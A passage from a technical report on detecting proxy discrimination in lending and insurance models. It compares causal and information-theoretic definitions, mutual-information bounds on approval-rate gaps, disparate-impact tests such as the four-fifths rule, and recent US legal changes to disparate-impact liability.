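Kumar and colleagues describe a 2007 credit scoring study in which the Federal Reserve tested whether credit characteristics were proxies for race or ethnicity. The Federal Reserve reasoned that a characteristic that predicts "solely" as a stand-in for demographics would stop predicting in a model that controlled for them, or in a sample from one demographic group. The characteristics it studied remained predictive, so it concluded that they were not proxies.

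The Federal Reserve's "solely" is much more lenient than Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part." A feature could get nine-tenths of its predictive power from race and still pass the Federal Reserve's test. If the lender has no income data, the savings account passes, but controlling for race lowers its repayment gap from 12 points to 10.7, so a small part of its usefulness comes from race. Kumar and colleagues add that the test suited linear models, where each variable has one coefficient, and that researchers disagree on how to measure a variable's importance in more complex models.

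Prince and Schwarcz also divide proxy discrimination into three types according to why the protected attribute is predictive:

- In causal proxy discrimination, the attribute itself brings about the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is almost certain to cause it, so a model without genetic tests will use whatever hints at the gene, such as family history or visits to a support group's website.
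- In opaque proxy discrimination, the attribute stands in for a cause that nobody can yet measure well. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to record. Devices that log sudden braking may eventually make sex unnecessary as a predictor.
- In indirect proxy discrimination, the true cause is measurable but missing from the data. An employer needs tall workers and has no record of height, so the model infers sex from something like viewing habits, and height from sex.

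The loyalty card is of the indirect type, and the remedy is to record income. Once the model has income, the card adds nothing to its predictions. For the other two types, Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable", because a better algorithm with more data will find better substitutes. That is plausible if the data contain good substitutes, but they also say it is extremely hard to tell in advance how likely a particular model is to discriminate by proxy, since most outcomes have several causes.

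### Three causal diagrams for one table

Kilbertus and colleagues define proxies using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. A proxy is any variable that the protected attribute influences, directly or through other variables, and that the analyst decides should not affect the decision. The analyst can also name "resolving variables", which the attribute influences in a way that is considered acceptable. Department choice might be one at Berkeley. On a sceptical view, every path from the attribute to the decision is discriminatory unless it passes through a resolving variable. On a benevolent view, only paths that pass through a proxy are discriminatory.

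The same 0.029 nats can come from quite different diagrams:

- Race → loyalty card. Race affects where people live and therefore where they shop.
- Race → income → savings account. Race affects income, for example through discrimination by employers, and income affects saving.
- Disability ← income → savings account. Here the protected attribute is disability. Poverty damages some people's health and also prevents them from saving.

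Conditioning on income separates the loyalty card from the savings account, but it doesn't separate the two savings diagrams. The conditional mutual information is zero in both, and they can produce identical tables of all three columns. The definitions still disagree about them. In the race diagram, the savings account is a descendant of race, so Kilbertus and colleagues would let an analyst label it a proxy for race, or excuse it by naming income as a resolving variable. In the disability diagram, the account isn't a descendant of disability, so it could not be a proxy for it. Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends first on whether the account predicts repayment because of its link to the attribute, which the diagrams can't show because they leave out repayment.

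Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even if everyone agrees on the resolving variables, no criterion calculated from the joint distribution of the attribute, features, outcome and prediction can always determine whether the best possible predictor has a discriminatory path. The proof uses two causal diagrams that generate the same data, only one of which has such a path. A reviewer therefore needs knowledge from outside the table, such as how the employer set salaries.

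One way to test a finished model is to intervene on the proxy, setting it to different values, and see whether the distribution of decisions changes. Suppose living in a certain district lowers a person's credit score by half a unit, and the model multiplies the credit score by two. Moving someone into the district then lowers the model's output by one point. Deleting the district from the model's inputs leaves that penalty in place. To remove it, the model would have to keep the district as an input and add one point for the people who live there.

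Tschantz sorts these definitions by the relationships they require. All of them involve capacity and use, but Kilbertus and colleagues define both causally, while the method of Datta and colleagues measures capacity as association. Prince and Schwarcz require that the capacity be the reason for the use. Tschantz finds counterexamples to both causal and associational definitions. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Their willingness seems a clear proxy for health costs, but neither causes the other, because health affects both. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is associated with race, but a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia uses the test for its information about the disease. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the association. Tschantz concludes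 that no single definition is correct.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that causal definitions will help enforce US lending law, because nobody can check a causal diagram's assumptions against the data. They also cite critics who object that some supposed effects of race are part of what race is in a given society, so an arrow from race to those effects misdescribes their relationship. I(X;S|E) at least requires only a list of accepted factors, which a regulator and a lender can debate without agreeing on every arrow.

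### Splitting discrimination into exempt and non-exempt parts

The same calculation can be applied to decisions. *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) starts from laws that excuse some differences. The US Equal Pay Act, for instance, allows pay differences between men and women that seniority or merit explains. Fire departments may also require applicants to lift a heavy weight, even though this excludes more women than men. Such features are exempt, and the aim is to measure only the discrimination they don't explain. The obvious candidate is I(S;D|E), where D is the decision and E the exempt features.

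They want a measure with four properties:

- It is zero if every feature is exempt.
- It is above zero if the decision reveals something about S that the exempt features do not.
- It can detect discrimination that the exempt features mask in the totals.
- It is zero if S has no causal influence on the decision.

I(S;D|E) has the first three. For example, a system might show an advertisement for expensive housing only to white people with high incomes and Black people with low incomes. If the four combinations of race and income are equally common, I(S;D) is zero, as it was for the masked lending model in the previous section. But given a person's income, whether they see the advertisement completely reveals their race, so I(S;D|E) is 0.693 nats.

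It lacks the fourth because two influences of S can cancel out. Suppose, in an artificial version of one of their examples, that E is a test result instead of income, and that the test measures ability correctly for white people but gives Black people the opposite result. A model that knows each person's race can reverse the error and select exactly the able people. Changing someone's race would then change their test result but not the decision. Yet the table has the same counts as the housing table, with "high result" in place of "high income", so I(S;D|E) is again 0.693 nats. Any other measure calculated from the counts must also have the same value in both cases, so it will either miss the discriminatory advertisement or flag the corrected test. Dutta and colleagues prove that no observational measure can have both of the last two properties.

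Their own measure has all four but requires a causal model. Roughly, it measures the information about S that is present both in I(S;D|E) and in how the decision would respond to a change in S, so it is zero when either contains none. They use it to split total discrimination into exempt and non-exempt parts, and to split each of those into a part visible in the decisions and a masked part. Most lenders have no causal model they could defend, so I(S;D|E) is the practical choice, provided the reviewer checks a high value for cancellation.

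Dutta and colleagues also tried it as a penalty during training. In a simulation, a model chose who would see an advertisement for an editing job that required good English. Its inputs were a score for writing samples, a score for browsing history and a measure of how near the person lived. Native speakers scored higher on the first two, and the writing score was exempt. With the penalty at its stronger setting, the models looked like this:

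| Penalty on the model | Weight on writing | Weight on browsing | Weight on proximity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 98.5% |
| Information about native speakers | 1.01 | 1.03 | 13.9 | 70.2% |
| The same, given the writing score | 2.05 | 0.02 | 2.57 | 80.8% |

The unconditional penalty made proximity outweigh both language-related scores, although proximity has little to do with editing. The conditional penalty kept the writing score and almost eliminated browsing history. The accuracy figures understate the benefit, because browsing had counted in people's favor in the historical labels. But the researchers designed the simulation, and real features rarely divide so neatly into exempt and suspect ones.

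### Regression tests for prices

Insurers mostly set prices, and regression is the more common tool for auditing them. The auditor regresses the price on the protected attribute and the accepted risk factors, and the coefficient on the attribute estimates the average price gap between people with the same risk. This test is related to I(S;D|E), but it would miss the differences in the housing advertisement example, which average out to zero across the two income levels.

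Huang and Hooker ran it on the Illinois car insurance quotes described in the previous section. Premiums in majority non-white ZIP codes were 35.5% higher on average, while the state's figure for insurance losses was 11.6% higher. After they controlled for that figure and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, all 34 insurers still charged more in the majority non-white codes, by 9% to 43%, or $34 to $158 a year.

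They argue that auditors usually calculate the uncertainty of such results incorrectly. The textbook formula treats whatever the regression fails to explain as random noise. But a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer, so the unexplained part is the difference between the auditor's simple equation and the insurer's real one, and it may be larger in some kinds of area than in others. They propose a "sandwich" formula that uses the size of the error in each area. It multiplied the standard errors by between 0.69 and 1.78, although the price gaps were statistically significant with either formula. The sandwich formula still treats ZIP codes as independent, but neighbouring codes often share a pricing territory, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

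Huang and Hooker also put the burden of proof on the insurer, which passes only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within a tolerance set in advance. A small sample therefore leads to a verdict of "insufficient information" instead of a pass. They required the gap to be under 5% of the average premium and the price ratio to be between 0.8 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, but 17 of them met the ratio requirement and failed only the 5% limit, so the verdict for half the insurers depended on which tolerance the auditor chose.

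To find the column responsible, the auditor can use the coefficient comparison described in the previous section, but its result depends heavily on the other controls. In the lender's table, a regression of repayment on the savings account alone gives a coefficient of 12 points. Adding race lowers it to 10.7, a shift of 11%, just over the 10% at which Huang and Hooker flag a variable. If both regressions include income, the savings coefficient is zero in each, so there is nothing to flag. Tschantz also points out that when two columns predict equally well, ridge regression, a method that penalises large coefficients, gives each of them half the weight. Either one can then look like a proxy for the other, depending on which the auditor adds second.

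Colorado has proposed requiring life insurers to make this comparison. The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have them estimate applicants' race from names and addresses and test approvals and premiums each year. They could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differed from white applicants' by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, or if its premium rate was significantly different and at least 5% above the average, the insurer would run two regressions on all its variables, one including race and one without it. Any external data source whose coefficient differed between the two would count as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer would have to fix it.

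The draft sets no minimum size for that difference. Coefficients almost always change a little when a variable is added to a regression, so if the rule were read literally, nearly every external source would fail once an insurer reached this stage. Huang and Hooker add their 10% minimum for this reason.

The draft's definitions also determine which factors are suspect. Credit scores, home ownership and education count as external data and are subject to the comparison. Income that the applicant states on the form counts as a "traditional underwriting factor" and is exempt, but it is not among the controls allowed in the first round. An insurer whose approvals differed by race only because of income could therefore fail the first round, and in the second the difference could be attributed only to its external data.

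The rule has not taken effect. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state reissued guidance in June 2026 confirming that it had not yet adopted testing standards and that life, car and health insurers need not describe such tests in their annual reports until it does.

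## How mutual information relates to disparate-impact tests

A disparate-impact test compares how often each group of applicants succeeds. It uses only the decisions and each applicant's group, regardless of how the lender reached those decisions. A feature screen examines the inputs instead. The two are mathematically linked, but the link is weak enough in some cases that a lender can do well on one and badly on the other.

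### Statistics calculated from decisions

Let p₁ be the selection rate of the protected group, p₀ that of the comparison group, and r the rate for everyone. The usual statistics are:

- The adverse impact ratio is p₁/p₀.
- The gap, or difference in selection rates, is p₀ − p₁.
- The standardised mean difference, also called Cohen's d, is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. For decisions coded 1 and 0, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)). The statistic also works for credit scores and interest rates, which have no selection rate.
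- A significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines on hiring, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A smaller difference can also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that the ratio of selection rates and the standardised difference have long been used in employment cases and also suit lending. According to JD Supra, New York's financial regulator suggests both measures to insurers, along with significance tests, odds ratios for denials and marginal effects.

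Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to a protected group, and the lender approves 50% of the comparison group and 40% of the protected group. The ratio of approval rates is 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. The gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points, the standardised difference is 0.20, and the mutual information between decision and group, I(D;S), is 0.0051 nats.

Whether the gap is significant depends on the number of applicants, because the G statistic is 2N times the mutual information (see the section on estimation). With 100 applicants, G is 1.0, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time. With 1,000 applicants, G is 10.1, and the probability falls to 0.15%. The gap becomes significant at the 5% level at about 380 applicants. The ratio is 0.80 at every sample size, but with only 100 applicants a single decision can shift it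 noticeably. The lender approved 25 people from one group and 20 from the other, so one more approval in the protected group would raise the ratio to 0.84 and one fewer would lower it to 0.76.

Because the statistics can disagree, some analysts require agreement between them. *Measuring Personality through Images*, which validates a test for job applicants, counts a group difference only if at least two of three conditions hold: a ratio below 0.80, a medium or large standardised difference, and a gap of more than two standard deviations. The lender with 1,000 applicants would pass, since only the last condition holds.

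Kumar and colleagues report that in US credit cases, higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare the selection rates of qualified applicants, not just raw approval rates, because information about creditworthiness is available.

### From inputs to decisions

A model cannot put more information about the protected attribute into its decisions than its inputs contain. The chain rule shows why. It gives two ways of adding up what the inputs X and the decision D together reveal about S:

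I(X,D;S) = I(X;S) + I(D;S|X)

I(X,D;S) = I(D;S) + I(X;S|D)

If the decision depends on S only through X, it reveals nothing more about S once X is known, so I(D;S|X) is zero. The two totals are equal, which leaves I(D;S) = I(X;S) − I(X;S|D). The last term cannot be negative, and therefore

I(D;S) ≤ I(X;S)

The data-processing inequality holds for any model, however complicated, including one that adds random noise. But X has to include everything that influences the decision. If a loan officer meets the applicants and overrides the model, the officer's impressions are also an input, and the table does not contain them.

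The inequality also gives a lower bound on the information in the inputs. Approval rates of 50% and 25% for two equal-sized groups carry 0.034 nats about group membership, so the inputs together must carry at least that much. If a reviewer's feature screen finds less, it has missed a column, a combination of columns or a human influence on the decisions.

### The largest gap that the information allows

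The mutual information between decision and group is zero exactly when the selection rates are equal, as *InfoFair* (2021) points out. When it is above zero, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between the rates. For a yes/no outcome, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two rates, a and b, is at least 2(a − b)² nats. If the protected group's share of applicants is q and the mutual information is I nats, the gap is therefore at most √(I / (2q(1 − q))).

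1. The mutual information is the average divergence of each group's rate from the overall rate, or q × KL(p₁‖r) + (1 − q) × KL(p₀‖r).
2. The protected group's rate differs from r by (1 − q)g, and the comparison group's rate differs from it by qg.
3. Pinsker's inequality then gives I(D;S) ≥ 2q(1 − q)²g² + 2(1 − q)q²g², which simplifies to 2q(1 − q)g².
4. Rearranging gives the limit:

g ≤ √( I(D;S) / (2q(1 − q)) )

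Because of the data-processing inequality, the formula still holds if I(X;S) replaces I(D;S). It then bounds the gap for every model built on the inputs X.

In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for any decision rule. They observed that earlier researchers had reduced I(X;S) in the hope of narrowing the gap and had justified this by the data-processing inequality, which doesn't limit the gap in selection rates without a formula to convert nats into a gap. For small amounts of information, their limit is twice as wide as the one given by the formula above, because they measure the distance between the groups' distributions by the full sum of absolute differences instead of half of it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*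 (2025) uses their result to limit the gap for every model trained on a transformed table.

The largest gap in approval rates that a policy can produce is often smaller than the formula's ceiling. In the invented city, where postal code gives 0.368 nats about race, the ceiling is 86 points, but the most unequal policy, which approves everyone from one code and nobody from the other, produces a gap of 80. In the Adult data, the relationship column gives 0.272 nats about sex, and the ceiling is 78 points. The most unequal policy there approves only husbands, who are 60% of the men and almost none of the women, so the gap is about 60 points.

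There is also a floor. Some decision rule can always produce a gap at least as large as the feature's share of entropy:

largest possible gap ≥ I(X;S) / H(S)

Because the entropy curve bends downwards, the entropy of S among people who share one value x of X is at least H(S) multiplied by the smaller of P(x|protected)/P(x) and P(x|comparison)/P(x). Averaging over all values gives H(S|X) ≥ H(S) × (1 − largest gap), so the largest gap is at least the share of H(S) that X removes. The relationship column removes 43% of the entropy and so allows a gap of at least 43 points, while the postal code removes 53% and allows at least 53.

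The lower bound on the achievable gap is more useful than the upper bound when a reviewer estimates the joint information with a classifier, because the log loss gives only a lower bound on I(X;S). If the classifier recovers 30% of the entropy of S, some model on those inputs could produce a gap of 30 points or more. To prove that a gap is impossible, the reviewer needs an upper bound on I(X;S). Gupta and colleagues obtain one by transforming the data in a controlled way, but an ordinary lender's table does not provide one.

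Low scores for individual columns do not limit the gap that a combination of them can produce. The two coin-toss columns each score zero, but a lender who approves only people with matching tosses approves all of one group and none of the other. The hundred weak columns described earlier are a more realistic case. Each could produce a gap of at most 10 points on its own, but a model using all of them would guess sex correctly 84% of the time. A lender who approved everyone the model classified as a man would approve 84% of the men and 16% of the women.

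A high score, for its part, shows only that a disparity is possible, because the model may not use the feature.

The limit on the gap is also much higher for small groups. Joint information of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 14 points for two equal groups, but to 71 points for a group that makes up 1% of applicants. When Gupta and colleagues extend their result to several groups at once, the smallest group's share dominates the formula, and with a 1% group even 0.0001 nats would allow any gap. Testing that group alone against everyone else gives a limit of 7 points for the same 0.0001 nats, which is another reason to score one group at a time. *FairSplit* (2026) uses a different measure of dependence, HSIC, but its bound has the same problem because it depends on the shares of the two smallest groups.

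The discussion so far concerns selection rates. As *Algorithmic fairness* explains, adverse impact came to mean a difference in selection rates when people made the decisions, but an algorithm can also differ between groups in its false-positive rate or its accuracy, and no algorithm can equalise everything. Those differences can arise even when the inputs reveal nothing about S. Suppose half of each racial group has high savings and the lender approves exactly those people, so the selection rates are equal. If 80% of the reliable borrowers in one group have high savings but only 60% in the other, the lender turns away 20% of the first group's reliable borrowers and 40% of the second's.

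### Similar scores, different ratios

The mutual information between decision and group does not track the adverse impact ratio:

| Protected group's share | Selection rates (comparison, protected) | Gap in points | Ratio | Standardised difference | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50%, 40% | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0051 |
| 50% | 4%, 1% | 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.0049 |
| 50% | 99%, 96% | 3 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.0049 |
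| 50% | 50%, 25% | 25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.034 |
| 2% | 50%, 25% | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0026 |

The top three rows have almost the same mutual information, though their ratios run from 0.25 to 0.97. Swapping approvals and refusals turns approval rates of 4% and 1% into 96% and 99%, but leaves mutual information unchanged because it doesn't depend on which outcome people want. The four-fifths rule compares approval rates, so it passes the lender who refuses 4% of one group and 1% of the other. The odds ratio for denials, one of the statistics on New York's list, is 4.1 for that lender and would flag the case.

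Mutual information behaves much more like the standardised difference. For small differences,

I(D;S) ≈ q(1 − q)d² / 2

where d is the standardised difference. With equal groups and d = 0.20 this gives 0.0050 nats, close to the exact value. The factor q(1 − q) explains the last two rows, where the lender treats the groups identically in both pools but the score drops by a factor of thirteen when the protected group shrinks from half of the applicants to 2%.

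Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, tested mutual information on simulated data with known levels of discrimination. Each run gave 10,000 people random scores, then reassigned their groups so that, within a chosen fraction of people, every member of the comparison group outranked every member of the protected group. That fraction was the true level of discrimination. With 90% of people in the protected group and 90% of outcomes positive, mutual information stayed near zero even when the ranking was as biased as possible. Žliobaitė also objects that mutual information understates intermediate levels of discrimination and has no sign, so it does not show which group is worse off, and advises against using it to quantify discrimination.

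The survey's preferred statistic is the normalised difference, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same overall selection rate. It clearly distinguishes the top two rows of the table, with values of 0.11 and 0.60. Žliobaitė also rejects ratios, because at low selection rates they can look alarming even when the ranking is only slightly biased. That objection is reasonable for research, but a lender still has to calculate the ratio because agencies and courts have used it.

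Some information theorists nevertheless define approximate equality of selection rates by mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) caps I(Y;S) at a small number, where Y is the output. The lender with a ratio of 0.80 and the one with a ratio of 0.25 would both meet a limit of 0.006 nats. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) sets a limit for each output value instead of for the average. For each value, it uses a chi-squared distance to compare the mix of groups among the people who receive that value with the mix in the whole population. For approvals, this distance is 0.012 when the rates are 50% and 40%, and 0.36 when they are 4% and 1%. The average is small in the second case because so few people are approved.

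The same problem affects inputs. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, worked out the worst ratio that any decision rule could produce from a given set of inputs. It depends only on the value of X that is most over-represented in the comparison group. If that value is B times as common there as in the protected group, the worst ratio is 1/B, which a lender reaches by approving only people with that value. No rule can do worse, because its ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the values it approves. B is the Bayes factor from the section on thresholds, and the cut-off of 19 suggested there corresponds to a ratio of about 0.05. Every decision rule would pass the four-fifths rule only if no value or combination of values had a Bayes factor above 1.25.

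Hardly any real table has columns that together carry no information about the protected attribute. Screening the inputs therefore cannot rule out disparate impact in advance, and the lender still has to calculate the disparate-impact ratio from the model's decisions.

### Disparate impact as a prediction problem

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connected the four-fifths rule to how well a classifier could guess a person's group from the other columns. It measures the guesses by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of the protected group that the classifier places in the comparison group and the share of the comparison group that it places in the protected group. A perfect classifier scores 0, and one that tosses a coin or gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5.

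The connection comes from using the lender's decision as the guess. Suppose the guesser says "comparison group" for everyone the lender approved and "protected group" for everyone it refused. The guess is wrong for the protected applicants who were approved, a share of p₁, and for the comparison applicants who were refused, a share of 1 − p₀. The balanced error rate is therefore

(p₁ + 1 − p₀) / 2 = (1 − g) / 2

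If the ratio is 0.8 or less, p₀ is at least 1.25 × p₁, and the balanced error rate is at most 1/2 − p₁/8. Feldman and colleagues prove that a data set admits disparate impact if and only if some predictor of the group has a balanced error rate at or below that threshold. For the lender with rates of 50% and 40%, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.4/8 = 0.45. Predicting the group from the lender's decisions gives an error of (0.4 + 0.5)/2, which is also 0.45 because the ratio is exactly 0.8.

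Their test for a data set follows directly:

1. Train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns, with the aim of minimising the balanced error rate.
2. Estimate p₁, the protected group's selection rate, from the data, and calculate 1/2 − p₁/8.
3. If the classifier's error is above that threshold, certify the data as free of disparate impact.

McNamara and colleagues tightened the result for the gap in approval rates, showing that the largest gap any decision rule can produce from the inputs is exactly 1 − 2 × the lowest achievable balanced error rate. The rule that attains it approves everyone whose input values are more common in the comparison group than in the protected group. In the Adult data, the lowest balanced error rate for the relationship column is about 0.20, so the largest gap is about 60 points, which is the gap produced by approving husbands.

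For the ratio, the certificate covers only decisions that select at least as large a share of the protected group as the estimate in step 2, because the threshold depends on that estimate. Suppose the only informative column has a value that 4% of the comparison group and 1% of the protected group share. The lowest possible balanced error rate is (0.01 + 0.96)/2 = 0.485. If the lender currently approves 40% of the protected group, the threshold is 0.45 and the data pass. However, a later model that approves only people with that column value would have a ratio of 0.25.

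Feldman and colleagues recognised part of this. As p₁ approaches zero, the threshold approaches 0.5 and the test becomes less effective. They describe an employer who invites many members of a protected group to interviews but hires few, which lowers p₁ and makes the discrimination harder to detect.

As with the log loss, a weak classifier can miss information about the group, so data can pass the test even when a stronger model could use that information.

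### What Feldman and colleagues found

They tried the test on three data sets:

- the New Haven firefighters' exam results, with 118 people and race as the protected attribute;
- the German credit data, with 1,000 people divided by age at 25;
- the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute.

To get data with different amounts of information about the group, they also made altered, or "repaired", versions of each table. Repair replaces each value with the median of the values at the same rank in every group. In their illustration, women's exam scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, and after the repair both have 625. A partial repair moves the scores only part of the way to the median. Ten degrees of repair by each of two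 methods, plus the original, gave 21 versions of each table.

On each version they trained three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes) to predict the group, then trained the same kinds to predict the outcome and measured the adverse impact ratio. Nearly every version the test certified had a ratio above 0.8. The exceptions lay very close to the line, and the researchers attributed them to error in estimating p₁. Many versions that failed certification also had ratios above 0.8. This is consistent with the theorem, because failure means only that some classifier could cause disparate impact. In those cases, at least one of their classifiers had a ratio near or below 0.8.

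The experiments are encouraging but not a demanding test of the repair. It works only on ordered values, so the researchers deleted every column with unordered values. In the Adult data, this removed relationship, marital status and occupation, the three strongest single proxies for sex. The test set for the firefighter data had only about 39 people.

The Adult results also suggest that a classifier missed some information about the protected attribute. Naive Bayes had a balanced error rate of 0.5 on several repaired versions of the data, yet the disparate-impact ratio in the outcome predictions kept improving with further repair. If 0.5 were the lowest achievable error, every decision rule would already give both groups equal rates, and the ratio could not improve. The repair can also miss information because it treats each column separately, so it would leave the two coin-toss columns unchanged.

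Full repair lowered the balanced accuracy of the outcome predictions from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data, and from about 72% to 50% on the German credit data, which is no better than chance.

### Why the balanced error rate suits small groups

An ordinary error rate is nearly useless for a small group. If 2% of applicants belong to it, always guessing "comparison group" is wrong only 2% of the time. Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond Fano's Inequality*, recommend the balanced error rate when one class is much larger than the other. The same guess scores 0.5 on this measure, because the measure averages the two groups' error rates, which are 100% for the small group and 0% for the comparison group.

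The lender in the earlier example approves 50% of the comparison group and 25% of the protected group. Using the decisions to guess the group gives a balanced error rate of (0.25 + 0.50)/2 = 0.375, whether the protected group is half of the pool or 2% of it. The mutual information between the decisions and the group falls from 0.034 to 0.0026 nats when the protected share drops from half to 2%, because each group counts in proportion to its size. Dividing by the entropy of S removes most of this difference, but the result still falls from 4.9% to 2.6%.

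McNamara and colleagues also give a ceiling on the gap based on conditional entropy, but it can be far too high when one group is small. They find the group share, up to one half, whose entropy equals H(S|X) in bits, divide it by the larger group's share, and subtract the result from 1. For the invented city with two equal groups, this gives exactly 80 points, tighter than the 86 from Pinsker's inequality. But for a group of 2% and inputs that reveal nothing about group membership, the ceiling is 1 − 0.02/0.98, or about 98 points, while the true maximum is zero.

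A reviewer who wants to keep mutual information can give the two groups equal weight. In the pool with a 2% group, each protected applicant then counts 49 times as much as each other applicant. The score returns to 0.034 nats, as in the evenly divided pool, and the ceiling on the gap simplifies to √(2 × I). The chain rule still holds under the new weights, so the reviewer can still add up the contributions of several columns.

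The balanced error rate is imprecise when one group is small, because that group's error rate has half the weight however few members it has. Among 10,000 applicants, a 2% group has 200 members, and a measured gap of 25 points has a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 31 points.

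## Deciding what to do with a flagged feature

After a review flags a feature, the lender can remove it, make it coarser, transform it, retrain the model under a penalty, or keep the feature and document why. The law in some places rules out some of these choices.

### What a flag counts for in US law

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a court ruling, but it can change which cases agencies bring and what their regulations contain. The housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulations in January 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

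The change that matters most for proxies is to Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers consumer and business credit. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A practice that met a legitimate business need could still fail the test if less disparate means would have met that need as well. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule effective July 21, replaced that provision with a statement that the Act contains no effects test.

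The Bureau argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics without mentioning effects, unlike the statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts could consider effects. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Some commenters who supported the change counted only one federal appeals court that had directly ruled that the Act covers disparate impact, and said others had merely assumed it. Opponents replied that no court had disagreed.

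Under the rule's new official commentary, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a neutral criterion can still violate the Act if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. On this reading, neither a high mutual information score nor a model that picked up a proxy without anyone noticing is a violation in itself.

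The harder case is a lender that flags a proxy and then keeps it. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* explains that the Supreme Court has defined intent under the Constitution as acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts apply the same standard here, a lender that keeps the savings account from the earlier example has a good defense, because the account predicts repayment within each racial group. A lender that keeps the loyalty card, knowing that it predicts repayment only through race, would struggle to give a reason that doesn't involve race.

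The Bureau also signalled that creditors may keep using proxy analysis and monitoring outcomes by group for their own purposes, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Fair-lending offices usually use "proxy analysis" to mean estimating applicants' race, as BISG does, so the signal should cover the race estimates that a feature review depends on.

Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims:

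| Law | What it covers | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | A plaintiff would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other loans secured by a home or spent on improving one | Plaintiffs can sue, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| State credit and civil-rights laws | Varies, and can include car loans and credit cards | Some states allow such claims whatever the CFPB's view of federal law |
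| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Plaintiffs can sue, and Congress wrote the burdens of proof into the statute in 1991 |

NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded creditors that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland wrote a ban on housing policies with discriminatory effects into law in May 2026. These laws prohibit certain outcomes without prescribing a statistical test, but a lender still has to test to find out whether it complies.

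Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. If either suit succeeds, the effects test could return, and a lender that stopped testing in July 2026 might have to defend models it never checked.

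The four-fifths guidelines carry less weight for lenders than any of these laws because they concern hiring, and the executive order's policy against disparate impact makes their future uncertain. Swisher's essay still treats the four-fifths rule as the existing benchmark and proposes a similar one for proxies. Lawmakers would set a threshold for the mutual information between an algorithm's classifications and a protected characteristic, and an algorithm that exceeded it would be presumed discriminatory.

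The advantage of Swisher's test is that nobody has to identify the responsible feature. But a single threshold would treat the two lenders in the previous section the same, even though their adverse impact ratios were 0.80 and 0.25. Lawmakers would also have to adjust the threshold for the size of each group.

Weaker supervision may change lenders' behaviour more than the legal arguments do. The people Black and colleagues interviewed were clear that regular examinations by regulators, not private lawsuits, drove most fair-lending work. One lawyer said of their firm's review that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Even before the rule, the CFPB had written in a memo that it would stop assessing bias on statistical evidence alone.

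### What a flag counts for in Europe

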